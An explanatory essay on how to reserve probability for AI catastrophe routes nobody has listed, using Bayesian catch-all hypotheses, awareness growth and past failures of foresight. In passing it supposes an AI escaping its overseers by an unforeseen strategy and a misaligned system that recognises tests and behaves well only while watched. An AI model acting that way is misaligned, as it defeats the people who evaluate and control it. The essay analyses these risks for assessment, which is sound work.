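# How to assign credence to AI catastrophe scenarios nobody has yet specified

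## What it means to give a probability to something nobody has described

Estimates of the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from a list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which here means human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. An assessor judges how probable each one is and adds up the results. The list is never complete, so the total leaves out any scenario the assessor didn't think of. Philosophers, statisticians and risk analysts have proposed several ways to estimate the probability of the missing scenarios, but they disagree about whether it is large or tiny, and about whether anyone can estimate it at all.

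Regulators who worry that a new drug will damage the liver do not know how often it will do so, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to count it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the most advanced AI systems, where many of the harms that worry people have never happened and others have not occurred to anybody. They quote Shevlane and colleagues (2023), who wrote that it is "difficult to anticipate all the different plausible pathways to extreme risk", but think "impossible" would be the better word.

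### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.8 is 80% confident that it will rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the two rules that most people who use credences accept. The first is that, at any one time, the credences in a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case must sum to 1, and the credence in any broader claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. The second is that when someone learns new evidence, their credence in every possibility it rules out drops to zero, and their remaining credences grow by a common factor until they sum to 1 again.

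Bayes' rule puts the learning step into a formula. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis H before the evidence E came in. P(H | E) is the posterior, the credence in H afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true, and is called the likelihood. *Bayesianism II* (Easwaran 2011) rightly calls that name confusing, since in ordinary speech the likelihood of a hypothesis means how probable the hypothesis is.

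Suppose an inspector has a credence of 10% that an AI model contains a hidden flaw. Her test raises an alarm for 80% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones, and it has just raised one for this model. Out of 100 such models, she would expect 10 to be flawed, with 8 alarms among them, and 90 to be sound, with 18 alarms. So 8 of the 26 expected alarms come from flawed models, and her credence should rise to 8/26, or about 31%.

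If the inspector had started with a credence of zero, the top of the fraction would have been zero, and no alarm could have raised her credence. The same is true of any possibility that starts at zero. The rules also don't determine the 10% she started with. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Two people can obey both rules, see the same evidence and still end up with very different credences because they started with very different ones. Most methods for estimating unlisted risk are in effect proposals about what the prior should be.

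### Three kinds of ignorance

"Nobody knows the probability" can describe different situations. The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" only for cases where calculation or past statistics give the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to any such group. In a typical case of Knight's uncertainty, people can describe what might happen and lack only its frequency.

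Carpenter and colleagues give an AI example of such a *described event of unknown probability*. In their scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory, and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars on a winter morning. 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. The event falls far short of a catastrophe in the sense used here, but the description is complete enough for an insurer to estimate the losses. Insurers have no record of similar attacks from which to calculate a rate.

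An *unspecified route* is a way to catastrophe whose general type is known but whose steps nobody has described. For example, an AI system more capable than its overseers might escape their control by a strategy that no human has worked out. Loss of control is a familiar worry, but the strategy is unknown. One possible reason is that highly capable models may find creative ways of reaching their goals, as Shevlane and colleagues point out.

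An *unconceived alternative*, in the strict sense, is a possibility that nobody has thought of, even as a general type. *Radical uncertainty* (Kay, 2016) gives the example of the economist Milton Friedman, who in 1976 would not have understood a description of a smartphone, let alone been able to say how probable it was that anyone would invent one. Nobody can give a current example for AI, because anything they described would already have been conceived, so a past omission has to serve instead. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that the usual accounts of AI risk describe abrupt and decisive events, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, and neglect a type in which smaller harms, including disinformation and cyberattacks, weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. An assessor who had read only the usual accounts would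 have left gradual collapse off her list entirely, rather than giving it a low probability. The example is imperfect because somebody did think of this type.

Writers often call this last kind of ignorance "radical uncertainty", the term Kay and King use in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). Their term also covers vagueness, ambiguity and ill-defined problems, and they say their main interest lies between the improbable events that a distribution can describe and the wholly unimaginable. Knight had already noticed the unimaginable. Near the end of a list of things that make judgement uncertain, he adds, "for completeness", occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as a mistake, and then returns to business decisions.

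Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) hold that people cannot judge the probability of possibilities they have never imagined. Carpenter and colleagues come close to this view. They note that standard probability theory needs events that someone can state and tell apart, and that probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning" when the outcomes cannot be listed. Kay says that a reader who asked him which "black swans", events that nobody has imagined, were most likely in the next five years had completely missed the point.

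All this is true of unconceived possibilities taken one at a time. Friedman could not have held a credence about smartphones, but he could have held one about the claim that, within forty years, most people would carry some device that nobody in 1976 had described. He could have understood that claim, which is either true or false, without picturing the device. Similarly, once an assessor has fixed her list, "the outcome depends on something that is not on this list" is a definite statement. The statement and its negation exclude each other and cover every possibility, which is all that the first rule of credence requires. She still has no obvious basis for choosing the number.

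Knight wrote that when people face a single case, they act the same way whether or not they can measure their uncertainty. He said they turn their opinion into odds and treat those odds like any others. This supports assigning such probabilities, although people often cite Knight against it.

### A running example

Suppose an assessor wants to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe this century. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish four ways in which trouble could begin, and the assessor writes out one route for each, step by step. Her credences are invented for illustration. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction.

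- **Misalignment, 2%:** an AI system pursues objectives that diverge from those its designers intended.
- **Misuse, 1%:** people do deliberate harm with a system that works as designed.
- **Organisational failure, 0.5%:** a developer with confused lines of responsibility deploys something unsafe.
- **Competition, 0.5%:** rivals deploy systems before adequate safeguards exist.

The sum is 4%, provided the routes exclude one another, but real ones might not. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that these mechanisms interact. A race between companies, for example, could easily lead one of them to deploy a misaligned system. To avoid counting such a case twice, the assessor assigns each combination of listed routes to the route that began it.

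A second bookkeeping decision matters more. Her 2% covers only the misalignment route she wrote out, not every form of misalignment. If it covered every form, the 4% would already include the unspecified misalignment routes, and adding probability for them later would count them twice. Under her definition, the list excludes unspecified routes, unconceived alternatives, and any catastrophe that starts along a listed route but depends on a step nobody wrote down.

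The credence missing from her total is the product of two others:

u = q × r

Here q is the credence that the outcome, meaning how humanity fares with AI this century, depends on a development not on the list, and r is the credence that the outcome is catastrophic if it does. Their product u is the risk from unlisted developments, so her full credence in an AI catastrophe is 4% + u.

Guessing u directly would be simpler, but it invites a mistake. A person reads about developments that earlier experts failed to foresee, concludes that AI will surprise us too, and becomes more frightened. Those failures are evidence about q, but they provide little evidence about r, because an unforeseen development may well be harmless. Friedman could not imagine the smartphone, for example, and it did not end civilisation. An unforeseen development may even prevent a disaster. If a safety technique that nobody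 has yet imagined does so, the outcome has depended on an unlisted development, so q should include that case.

Separating q from r matters because the effect of raising q depends on r. The assessor might raise q from 10% to 50% after considering the history of failed foresight. If r is 10%, u rises from 1% to 5%, which is more than the total probability of her whole list. If r is 0.1%, u rises only from 0.01% to 0.05%. Since q cannot exceed 1, u can never exceed r, however poor human foresight turns out to be.

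Evidence about r has to come from elsewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that for a hazard to end in extinction or irreversible collapse, its effects must spread widely, intervention must fail, and people must then fail to survive or recover. Each step needs its own argument. Human populations are scattered and live in very different circumstances, which counts against extinction by many routes, including ones nobody has described. This gives us some evidence about r. Permanent disempowerment is harder to bound in this way, because it could happen through gradual delegation, without a disaster.

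Forecasters also think harm from AI is much more likely than catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Even that catastrophe could leave most people alive. These forecasts cover AI harm in general, so they do not measure r, but they are a reason not to infer that everything will go badly wrong from the likelihood that something will.

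Some considerations could push q and r up together. If an AI system's strategy is unforeseeable because the system is far more capable than people, then its capability is the source of both the surprise and the danger. An assessor who finds that persuasive needs an argument about capable systems, which a record of past surprises won't provide.

### What counts as nonnegligible

Nobody can check the claim that the unlisted risk is negligible without a threshold. Here, u is nonnegligible if it is at least 0.1% over this century. This threshold applies to u alone, because the probability of the listed routes is already forty times as high.

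The probability below which people can reasonably ignore a risk depends on the stakes and on how burdensome a precaution would be, and no fact about AI determines it. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, and anyone who reasons that way will want a much lower threshold for easy precautions. A government weighing burdensome restrictions may want a higher one. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, for instance, says that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously be enough to make the issue a top priority if the figure were trustworthy.

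The table gives u for a few values of q and r, none of which is absurd on its face.

| | r = 0.1% | r = 2% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 5% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 1% |
| q = 20% | 0.02% | 0.4% | 4% |
| q = 50% | 0.05% | 1% | 10% |

In the left-hand column, the unlisted share is so small beside the 4% that ignoring it barely changes the assessor's total. In the bottom-right entry, it is two and a half times the 4% she listed, which brings her full credence to 14%. Six of the nine entries reach the threshold of one in a thousand. Four would reach a threshold of one in a hundred, and eight would reach one in ten thousand.

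Published estimates of the total risk already differ by orders of magnitude. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI, the concerned group estimated a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group estimated 0.12%.

The essay on unreliable probabilities concludes from such spreads that the numbers are guesses. It argues that forecasters have no class of past cases to count and no theory to calculate from, and that no model can give the probability that it is itself wrong. The last point directly challenges q. A sceptic can consistently reject every figure on these grounds, including the 4%, but if she publishes 4% as the whole risk, she can't also claim ignorance about the rest. A total of 4% sets u to zero, which is a more confident claim than any entry in the table. To avoid making that claim, an assessor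 has to reserve some credence for a catch-all hypothesis, which says that the truth is something not on her current list.

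## Reserving credence for "none of the above"

In the running example, q is the assessor's credence in the catch-all hypothesis. The catch-all comes from the philosophy of science, where it was introduced because scientists can use Bayes' rule to move credence between the theories they have, but the rule doesn't cover what to do when somebody thinks of a new one.

Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. In the nineteenth century no physicist had any credence in special relativity, because nobody had formulated it. Physicists later came to accept it for good reasons. But if a theory nobody has formulated counts as having a credence of zero, no later evidence can raise that credence.

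In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a remedy he called tempered personalism, which adds a requirement of open-mindedness to the personalist view that probabilities are people's degrees of belief. An inquiry starts with a limited set of "seriously proposed hypotheses" and adds more as people propose them, while the catch-all covers everything outside the set. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, trace part of this idea to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability.

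In 1992, John Earman described how the catch-all could serve as "a well for initial probabilities for as yet unborn theories". When someone formulates a new theory, scientists "shave off" part of the catch-all's credence and give it to that theory, leaving the credences of older theories unchanged. Earman objected that each new theory draws on whatever credence its predecessors left, so a later theory may start with too little to compete. He also doubted that shaving off accurately describes scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically unlike anything before it.

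### What is missing from Bayes' rule

Wesley Salmon complained two years before Earman of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability. Part of the trouble is that nothing fixes its prior. Scientists can judge how plausible a new theory is by comparing it with established ones, but they can't do this with the catch-all, whose only content is that the listed theories are all false.

The likelihood is a worse problem. To update on evidence E, a reasoner needs the probability of E if the catch-all is true, and she can't work out what a theory predicts when she doesn't know what the theory is. Let c be the prior of the catch-all and x the unknown probability of E if the catch-all is true. For the first of n listed hypotheses, Bayes' rule becomes:

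P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) / [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ) + c × x]

The denominator of this fraction is the same for every listed hypothesis, and it contains c × x. So one unknown likelihood leaves all the posteriors unknown, even those of well-understood hypotheses.

An example in *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) shows how large the effect can be. A food inspector tests five dishes at a restaurant for salmonella, and all five test positive. Each dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The probability of five positives is therefore one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in three thousand for a careless one.

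Suppose she began with equal credence in the two kinds of kitchen and reserved just 1% for a catch-all. Her credence that the kitchen is careless should now be somewhere between 1.6% and almost 100%, depending on x, the probability of five positives under the catch-all. It is lowest if they would be inevitable (x = 1) and highest if they would be impossible (x = 0).

She can still compare the two kitchens. Both posteriors have the same unknown denominator, which cancels when she divides one by the other, so a careless kitchen remains about three million times as probable as a careful one.

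The assessor is in the same position, though to a lesser degree. Suppose q is 0.3, and the events of the next ten years had a 50% chance of happening under each possibility on her list. If those events had a 10% chance under the catch-all, her credence in the misalignment route should rise from 2% to 2.6%. If they had a 90% chance, it should fall to 1.6%. Either way, she should still think the misalignment route is twice as probable as the misuse route.

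### Leaving the number blank

Wenmackers and Romeijn build *open-minded Bayesianism* on the part that survives. They give the catch-all a prior above zero but leave its exact value unspecified, so a set of probabilities, rather than a single one, represents the reasoner's state of mind.

Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal has two basic versions. In the "vocal" version, the reasoner writes the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood into her calculations as symbols. In the "silent" version, she leaves the catch-all out and treats every credence as conditional on one of her listed hypotheses being true. They recommend using the silent version most of the time and switching to the vocal one when a new hypothesis turns up.

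In the restaurant example, the new hypothesis is that the test strips were contaminated, which would make every result positive. The inspector splits this off from the catch-all and asks what prior she would have given it before she tested anything. If she gives it the same prior as the two kitchens, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. She has run no new tests, but the old results count in favour of the hypothesis even though she thought of it only after seeing them. A sensible inspector would reason this way.

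Wenmackers and Romeijn accept the limitation that their reasoner has beliefs only on the supposition that her list contains the truth. These beliefs are enough to judge which of two listed theories the evidence favours. But estimating the total risk from AI also requires the probability that the truth is not on the list, and they leave that probability unspecified.

In January 2026, Rethink Priorities released the Digital Consciousness Model, which draws on several theories of consciousness to estimate how likely it is that an AI system is conscious. Its modellers chose not to assign a probability to an unknown theory being correct. This avoids an arbitrary figure, but readers who suspect that the right theory is missing have to adjust the estimate themselves.

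### Does an open-minded reasoner find the truth?

A theorem makes the choice of prior less worrying for standard Bayesians. If the true hypothesis starts with any credence above zero, the reasoner's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether this guarantee still holds when the reasoner keeps adding new hypotheses.

They found that it does if the number of new hypotheses has a limit. Once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis and no more new ones will follow, the open-minded reasoner is in the same position as a standard one. Without such a limit, the guarantee fails for every version that Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed.

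Suppose a process produces a 1 with 90% probability and a 0 otherwise, and a reasoner already has the correct hypothesis on her list. New hypotheses keep turning up, each implying that the next result is certain to be 0, and she gives each one slightly more than 10% of her credence when it appears. Her probability for a 0 then jumps above the correct 10% every time, so it never settles there.

A fixed reserve limits how much prior credence new hypotheses can take, but Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this isn't enough, because people can write a hypothesis after the fact to fit all the past data perfectly. After ten typical results from the process that generates the data, such a hypothesis needs a prior of only about 1 in 200 to end up with a tenth of the reasoner's credence. The danger here is that late theories keep getting too much credence, not too little as Earman feared.

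Their remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for old data. The reasoner treats it as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as she did, so it can gain an advantage only by predicting later data better. This restores a version of the guarantee. But it also prevents the inspector from counting her old test results as evidence against the strips, as Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted her to do. Those results were her whole reason for suspecting the strips.

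The remedy suggests that an AI scenario's detailed fit with last year's news is weak evidence that the rest of it will come true, because an author who already knows the news can easily write a scenario to explain it. The theorem is of little help to the assessor because it concerns the long run after somebody has formulated the truth. She needs a credence for a single century, when part of the truth may still be in the catch-all.

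### Keeping the old ratios

*Awareness growth* means coming to consider a possibility that one had not considered before. The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a general rule for it in 2013, under the name *reverse Bayesianism*. Let P be a person's credences before her awareness grows and P⁺ her credences afterwards. For any two old possibilities A and B that exclude each other and had credences above zero:

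P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Karni and Vierø's reverse Bayesianism runs ordinary learning backwards. In ordinary learning, evidence rules out some possibilities, and the credences in the rest grow by a common factor, so their ratios stay the same. Reverse Bayesianism also preserves these ratios, but it shrinks the old credences by a common factor to make room for a new possibility. Wenmackers and Romeijn follow the same rule for the hypotheses on their list.

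The rule is plausible when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a tenant who realises that her landlord might sell the flat. This gives her no reason to change her mind about whether the neighbours will be noisy. But Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule does not always hold.

Suppose you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. Relative to the possibility that they are just good friends, an affair now seems less probable than it did before. You had already considered both of these possibilities, but thinking of a third changed the ratio of their probabilities.

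Merely drawing a finer distinction can also change ratios. A filmgoer knows that tonight's film is in French or German and is either a thriller or a comedy. She then realizes that the language might be simple or difficult. She knows that the cinema's owner likes simple things, and she associates simple language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

A defender of the rule can reply that these stories involve two steps. The person first becomes aware of a new possibility and keeps her ratios, then learns something from it and changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as an artificial way to rescue the rule, because nothing in the stories corresponds to a separate second step. They may be right about the psychology, but the division is still useful for keeping track of credences. The assessor can first ask where a new route's credence should come from,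 and then whether the description has taught her anything about the other routes.

### Treating the catch-all like any other claim

De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the catch-all isn't peculiar, contrary to how everyone so far has treated it, and that standard Bayesians can handle new possibilities without any extra rule.

In de Canson's main example, someone receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. He has never heard of short stories. On her *refinement view*, his credences already cover "novel", "poems" and "other". When he learns about short stories, "other" splits into "short stories" and "something else". The overall set of possibilities doesn't grow, but he can now distinguish some that he used to lump together. The same thing happens when he learns that poems can be in verse or in prose, which nobody finds puzzling.

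Her opponents mainly argue that nobody can rationally assign a credence to a claim whose content is unknown. De Canson replies that people can know a good deal about a claim without knowing its content. A recipient who knows that the person who gave the book loves experimental literature can conclude that it is probably neither a novel nor a collection of poems, even without being able to name a third kind of book. Physicists who know how many earlier theories their predecessors abandoned may likewise have good reason to think that nobody has formulated the true theory.

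She adds that many ordinary claims are just as hard to assess. A recipient who has never discussed books with the giver may have no idea whether the gift is more likely to be a novel or a book of poems. If difficulty were a reason to refuse to assign a credence, Bayesians would have to stop reasoning about many of the things that interest them most.

Steele and Stefánsson instead question whether anyone can make sense of "all the other ways the world might be". They also think it misleading to say that people who don't suspect they have missed anything have a credence in a catch-all. De Canson concedes that a person may wrongly believe that novels and poems are the only kinds of book. Standard Bayesianism counts him as irrational for failing to recognise what is possible, but she regards this as an old problem with the theory's demand for perfect logic, one that awareness growth does not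 make worse.

This dispute matters less to the assessor than it might seem, because both sides let her put a number on q. She suspects that she has missed something, and for people like her Steele and Stefánsson accept what they call a *subjective catch-all*, which stands for the possibilities a person thinks she may have left out. They allow her to estimate its probability and consequences from what she already knows, such as how earlier technologies turned out. Neither side tells her what the number should be. De Canson's examples work because the book's recipient and the physicists have relevant evidence, and the case for any particular q has to rest on evidence of that kind.

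### What a new route does to the total

Suppose the assessor has settled on q = 0.3 and r = 0.1. Her unlisted risk u is then 3%, and her total is 7%. Her credences divide the future into four parts:

- **Catastrophe by a listed route:** 4%
- **No catastrophe, and nothing unlisted decides the outcome:** 66%
- **Catastrophe that depends on an unlisted development:** 3%
- **No catastrophe, because of or despite an unlisted development that decides the outcome:** 27%

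Somebody now describes a fifth route to catastrophe, and she gives it a 1% chance. Her reserve already covered this route, so she takes the 1% out of u. Her listed routes now come to 5%, u falls to 2%, and the total is still 7%.

An assessor with no catch-all must take the 1% from her existing credences. If she follows reverse Bayesianism, she multiplies them all by 0.99. Her original 4% becomes 3.96%, the new route adds 1%, and her total rises to 4.96%.

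| | Listed routes | Unlisted share u | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a catch-all, before | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| With a catch-all, after | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| No catch-all, before | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| No catch-all, after | 4.96% | 0% | 4.96% |

Both assessors have kept the ratios between their credences in the old routes, so reverse Bayesianism doesn't favour one assessor over the other. They differ in whether they had reserved any credence for routes not yet specified.

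The difference grows with each new scenario. If the assessor with no catch-all gives ten new routes 1% each as she adds them, her total reaches 13.2%, even if she learned nothing new about the world from the descriptions. Her total also depends on which kinds of scenario people like to describe. If someone describes a new way for things to go well and she gives it 1%, her original total falls from 4% to 3.96%. An assessor with a catch-all would take that 1% out of the 27% and leave her total unchanged.

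However, three new routes worth 1% each would use up the whole of u, and the assessor would then be claiming that no unlisted development could lead to catastrophe. If she doesn't believe that, she has to increase u, and her total rises after all. Her original 3% was an estimate of how much risk was missing from the list, and a steady supply of plausible new routes can show that it was too low.

The total of 7% is correct only if her 4% already allowed for the possibility that something unlisted decides the outcome. Many estimates come from models in which the listed possibilities share all the credence. If hers did, the 4% is conditional on the list being complete, and she has to multiply it by 0.7 before adding u. That gives 2.8% plus 3%, or 5.8%.

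### When a description is evidence

The total stays at 7% only if the assessor learns nothing from the description except that the route exists, and often she will learn more.

The new route may be more probable than the whole reserve. If she judges from the description that it has a 5% chance, her 3% reserve can't cover it. Her total has to rise to at least 9%, unless the description also gives her a reason to lower one of the old figures.

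A description can also change how likely she thinks an old route is, as the surprise party did for the affair. Suppose she kept misalignment at 2% partly because AI systems had behaved well in tests. Someone then explains how a misaligned system could recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, which makes the good results less reassuring. She might raise misalignment to 3% and leave misuse where it was. That would break the old two-to-one ratio and raise her total to 8%.

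The total can also fall. If developers read about the fifth route and close it off, its 1% moves to the outcomes without a catastrophe, and her total drops to 6%. The description has then changed the risk itself as well as her estimate of it.

Steele and Stefánsson's principle of *Awareness Reflection* helps to check all this. If a person expects to become aware of more possibilities, and expects nothing else to happen to her, then her credence now should equal the average of the credences she thinks she may have later, weighted by how probable she thinks each is. If she expected her more aware self to be more confident of something, she would have a reason to be more confident of it already.

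They support the principle with a betting argument. Someone who violates it will accept a series of bets that she considers individually fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. The argument applies only if she has credences about her future credences and trusts her future judgement. It wouldn't apply if she expected to be on mind-altering drugs, for example.

Suppose the assessor's total is 7%, and she thinks next year's new scenarios are equally likely to move it to 4% or 10%. The average is 7%, so she should keep her figure for now, even though she is sure it will change. If she thinks the scenarios are equally likely to leave it at 7% or raise it to 11%, the average is 9%, and she should move to 9% today. An assessor whose total has risen with almost every scenario she has read, and who expects this to continue, has been keeping too little in reserve.

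She still needs a basis for the reserve itself, since the 0.3 and the 0.1 were only illustrations. The case of de Canson's physicists suggests that she could look for evidence about q in how often earlier experts' lists turned out to omit the truth.

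## Learning from past failures to foresee

The best-known argument of this kind is about scientific theories rather than risk. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported as well as the ones they accepted. He concluded that today's scientists are probably failing in the same way. If he is right, and if his argument also applies to lists of dangers, the assessor has a reason to make q large.

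### Stanford's new induction

Scientists often reach a theory by elimination. They set out the rival explanations, find evidence against all but one, and accept the one that remains. The method is reliable only if the true explanation was among them.

Kyle Stanford thinks scientists have often failed to conceive of well-supported alternatives to their theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of mechanics, where Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to the present one. The evidence available in each period also strongly supported the later theories, but nobody had yet conceived of them. Stanford calls the inference from such cases to present science the "New Induction", and he concedes that history offers only fallible evidence for it.

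*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises Stanford's detailed cases, which come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Charles Darwin believed that parents' features directly cause the matching features of their offspring, and did not consider that inherited material might be a common cause of both. Francis Galton assumed that hereditary material itself develops into the organs it encodes. August Weismann never conceived of a process that would leave a full copy of an organism's hereditary information in its specialised cells. Stanford stresses that these men failed to think of the alternatives, rather than weighing and rejecting them. He also sets aside far-fetched possibilities, such as a demon who deceives everyone. The alternatives these men missed were serious, since later scientists came to accept them.

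De Canson's physicists doubted present theories because so many earlier ones had failed, an older argument called the pessimistic induction. In *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, Magnus (2009) argues that Stanford's version is richer than the original because it explains why science falls short.

Taken at face value, the New Induction limits credence in the best available theory to one half. If there is probably at least one unconceived theory as plausible as the best available one, then the catch-all deserves at least as much credence as the best theory, and the two credences can't sum to more than 1.

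### Do the old failures predict new ones?

Darwin, Galton and Weismann worked within about 25 years of one another. The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 2008 that the failures of individuals don't show that science as a whole fails. Other scientists soon supplied the missing ideas, and today's scientific community is far larger. Stanford replied that the space of serious possibilities seems to have no clear boundary, so we could not trust any finite search to exhaust it.

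Ruhmkorff finds no evidence for that reply in Stanford's history, which shows at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist. He points out that people are also bad at noticing tigers, but it doesn't follow that there is probably a tiger nearby. If each field has only a few plausible theories, every discovery leaves fewer to find, so a long record of replacements suggests that science is getting close to the truth.

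He also thinks the sample is biased. Stanford looked at successive theories of the same phenomenon, and all but one theory in such a series must be false by today's standards. If scientists are better at comparing theories than at inventing them, each discarded theory will usually have been replaced by a newly invented one. The historical record would therefore show this pattern whether or not current theories have unconceived rivals.

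Critics also complain that the argument's scope is undefined. Stanford exempts fields in which the possibilities are clearly exhausted, but if people can't tell when they have run out of alternatives, they can't tell which fields are exempt. And it is hard to say why mistakes about heredity in the 1870s should count against modern genetics, which is a very different science.

Some of this applies poorly to AI. The laws of heredity stayed the same while biologists looked for them, so the number of undiscovered theories could shrink. New AI systems and new uses for them keep creating possible dangers, so even if few are undiscovered today, that number would not stay small for a century. The point about communities applies better, since a large field that searches for AI scenarios will miss fewer of them than one assessor working alone.

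In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom considers the induction dubious and argues without it. He starts from the catch-all's unknown likelihood and asks anyone who trusts a well-confirmed theory why they are confident it would stay well confirmed if all the unconceived alternatives came to light. Without a good answer, he says, it is reasonable not to believe the theory.

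New discoveries can also change what old evidence means. Rowbottom imagines archaeologists in 1850 who find what look like pictures of ducks all over the temples of an ancient Iberian civilisation and conclude that ducks were sacred. A few years later, somebody discovers the remains of an extinct animal, the rabbit, and the pictures fit it just as well. Similarly, test results that reassure the assessor now could turn out to fit a catastrophe scenario that nobody had thought of.

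His challenge is a reason to doubt that 4% is the whole risk, but it doesn't give her a figure to use instead. It might also undermine almost any conclusion, since nobody can ever rule out every unimagined alternative. Criminal courts face the same difficulty. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that judges and jurors may presume they have considered every plausible scenario unless they have a good reason, beyond the bare possibility of an omission, to suspect otherwise. If they do have such a reason, they should not convict.

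In *Inductive Reasoning about Unawareness* (2013), the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin gave a formal account of how a person could have evidence that she is unaware of something. In the standard logic of belief and awareness, nobody can believe that there is a proposition she is unaware of, roughly because her picture of the world contains only the propositions she is aware of. Grant and Quiggin model a game that unfolds over time, in which players are aware of different things and become aware of more as they play. A player can look back and see that she used to be unaware of propositions she now considers, and she can see that other players are unaware of things she has noticed. Neither observation proves that she is missing something now, but both support that conclusion inductively.

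Someone assessing AI risk has both kinds of evidence. She can compare her current list of catastrophe scenarios with the one she would have written ten years ago and with her colleagues' lists. If every colleague has left out something she included, it would be odd if hers were the only complete list.

### Dangers missing from earlier lists

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks, or threats to humanity's long-term potential, of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the risks in his book. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Scientists first seriously discussed AI and its dangers in the 1950s, and biologists first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s. A scientist had suggested in 1896 that human activity could warm the planet, but the idea was not widely recognized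 as a risk until the 1980s.

The table gives some of Ord's own estimates for the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |

The essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his figures show only "the right order of magnitude". Even so, the figures generally rise from the natural hazards people have always lived with, to the dangers of the twentieth century, to those that depend on future technology. Some writers extrapolate that if each generation of technology has brought worse dangers than the last, the worst may be ones nobody has discovered yet. Ord's figure for unforeseen risks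 is as high as his figure for engineered pandemics, and he has said that it would be higher if he didn't expect humanity to become more careful. In a 2015 report on global risks, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put "unknown consequences" at only 0.1%.

Neither figure is an estimate of u, because both concern dangers from any source and Ord counts AI separately. His 1 in 10 for AI presumably covers unspecified routes as well as described ones, so adding his 1 in 30 to it would not fill the gap in the assessor's total.

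Nuclear weapons offer a closer parallel. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord points out that people worried from 1945 onwards that these weapons could end the world. But nobody thought of nuclear winter, the mechanism he considers a real threat, until 1982 and 1983. Few people had been looking for such mechanisms, and the idea came partly from studying dust storms on Mars. Ord thinks people were reasonable to worry during the almost forty years before anyone described this mechanism. He treats climate change similarly, and says his 1 in 1,000 estimate comes mainly from the thought that the models aren't good enough to exclude a mechanism he doesn't know about.

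Experts have also examined a danger and wrongly dismissed it. In 1940, two years before the Manhattan Project began, J. Harrington's *Scientific American* article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen" reassured readers that a nuclear chain reaction would not blow up New York. A French team had started a reaction in a mass of uranium under water, but the neutrons it released moved too fast to split many more atoms, so the reaction died out. The French scientists cautioned that this result might hold only under the conditions of their experiment, but according to Harrington, "most scientists agreed that it was very likely true in general".

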